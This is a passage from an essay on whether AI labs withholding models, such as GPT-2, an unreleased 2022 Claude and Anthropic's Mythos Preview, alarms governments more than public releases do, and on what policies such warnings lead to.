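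It is also unclear how much of the official response depended on ChatGPT. By 2026 governments had spent three years dealing with AI companies, and some had set up institutes to test their models. Security teams had AI tools of their own and could judge whether Anthropic's claims were plausible. All of this developed after chatbots became popular. Anthropic's size also depended on public interest in chatbots, and a big software company is more likely to return a call from a well-known supplier than from a start-up with 50 employees.

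In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text at scale. It released the full model that November. Holding the model back drew plenty of press coverage and some mockery, but governments responded far less than they did in 2023. A lab could evidently say its model was too dangerous to release without alarming governments much.

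But GPT-2 wrote rambling paragraphs, while Mythos found security holes in every major web browser. The contrast between 2019 and 2026 was probably due to both the audience and the model. The 2022 version of Claude doesn't help separate the two causes, because Anthropic held it back without telling the public, so only a small circle could have been alarmed.

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI could have privately shown officials a chatbot that wrote decent essays and made things up, and a more capable early version of GPT-4. It had no list of security flaws for Microsoft and Apple to confirm. OpenAI's long account of GPT-4's risks, published the following March, got much less attention than ChatGPT. Letting people try a model like that was probably the most persuasive demonstration available.

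Mythos therefore weakens the general claim that governments will act only after a wide release, but it weakens the claim about 2022 much less. It also suggests that ChatGPT's contribution to official alarm was temporary. If a model that can find flaws in every major browser will frighten a government regardless of what the public has been using, then some alarm would have come in 2026 anyway, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

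The value of those years depends on what governments could usefully have done with them. Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 and 2024 could easily have missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. Anthropic concluded that the right policy at the time was transparency rules requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants outside testing of the most powerful models, and a government power to block their release over risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. An early warning about a vague danger might produce only transparency rules, though it may also make stronger laws easier to pass later.

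### The models that labs choose to hold back

Anthropic made both decisions and chose when to make them. In 2022 it had no chatbot business to lose. In 2026 it could sell its other models while it worked on safeguards, so it could go two months without Mythos. A company about to run out of money, or one that thought its rivals were a week behind, might have decided differently or fared much worse by waiting. Google also held back a chatbot in 2022, but at least partly to protect its search business, so its delay is weak evidence of what happens when a lab waits for the sake of safety.

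Labs are also most likely to hold back the models that worry them most. It is therefore unsurprising that governments took Mythos seriously, and holding back a more ordinary model might not have the same effect. Outsiders also learn about an unreleased model only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. Labs may have held back other models for months with no effect on anyone, and those cases would be missing from the evidence.

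Nobody knows how people would have reacted to a release of Claude in September 2022, or what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026. Criminals might have used Mythos Preview for a wave of attacks before anyone could repair the flaws, and governments would then probably have been far more alarmed than they were. Judging a release only by the alarm it causes would mean counting those attacks in its favour.
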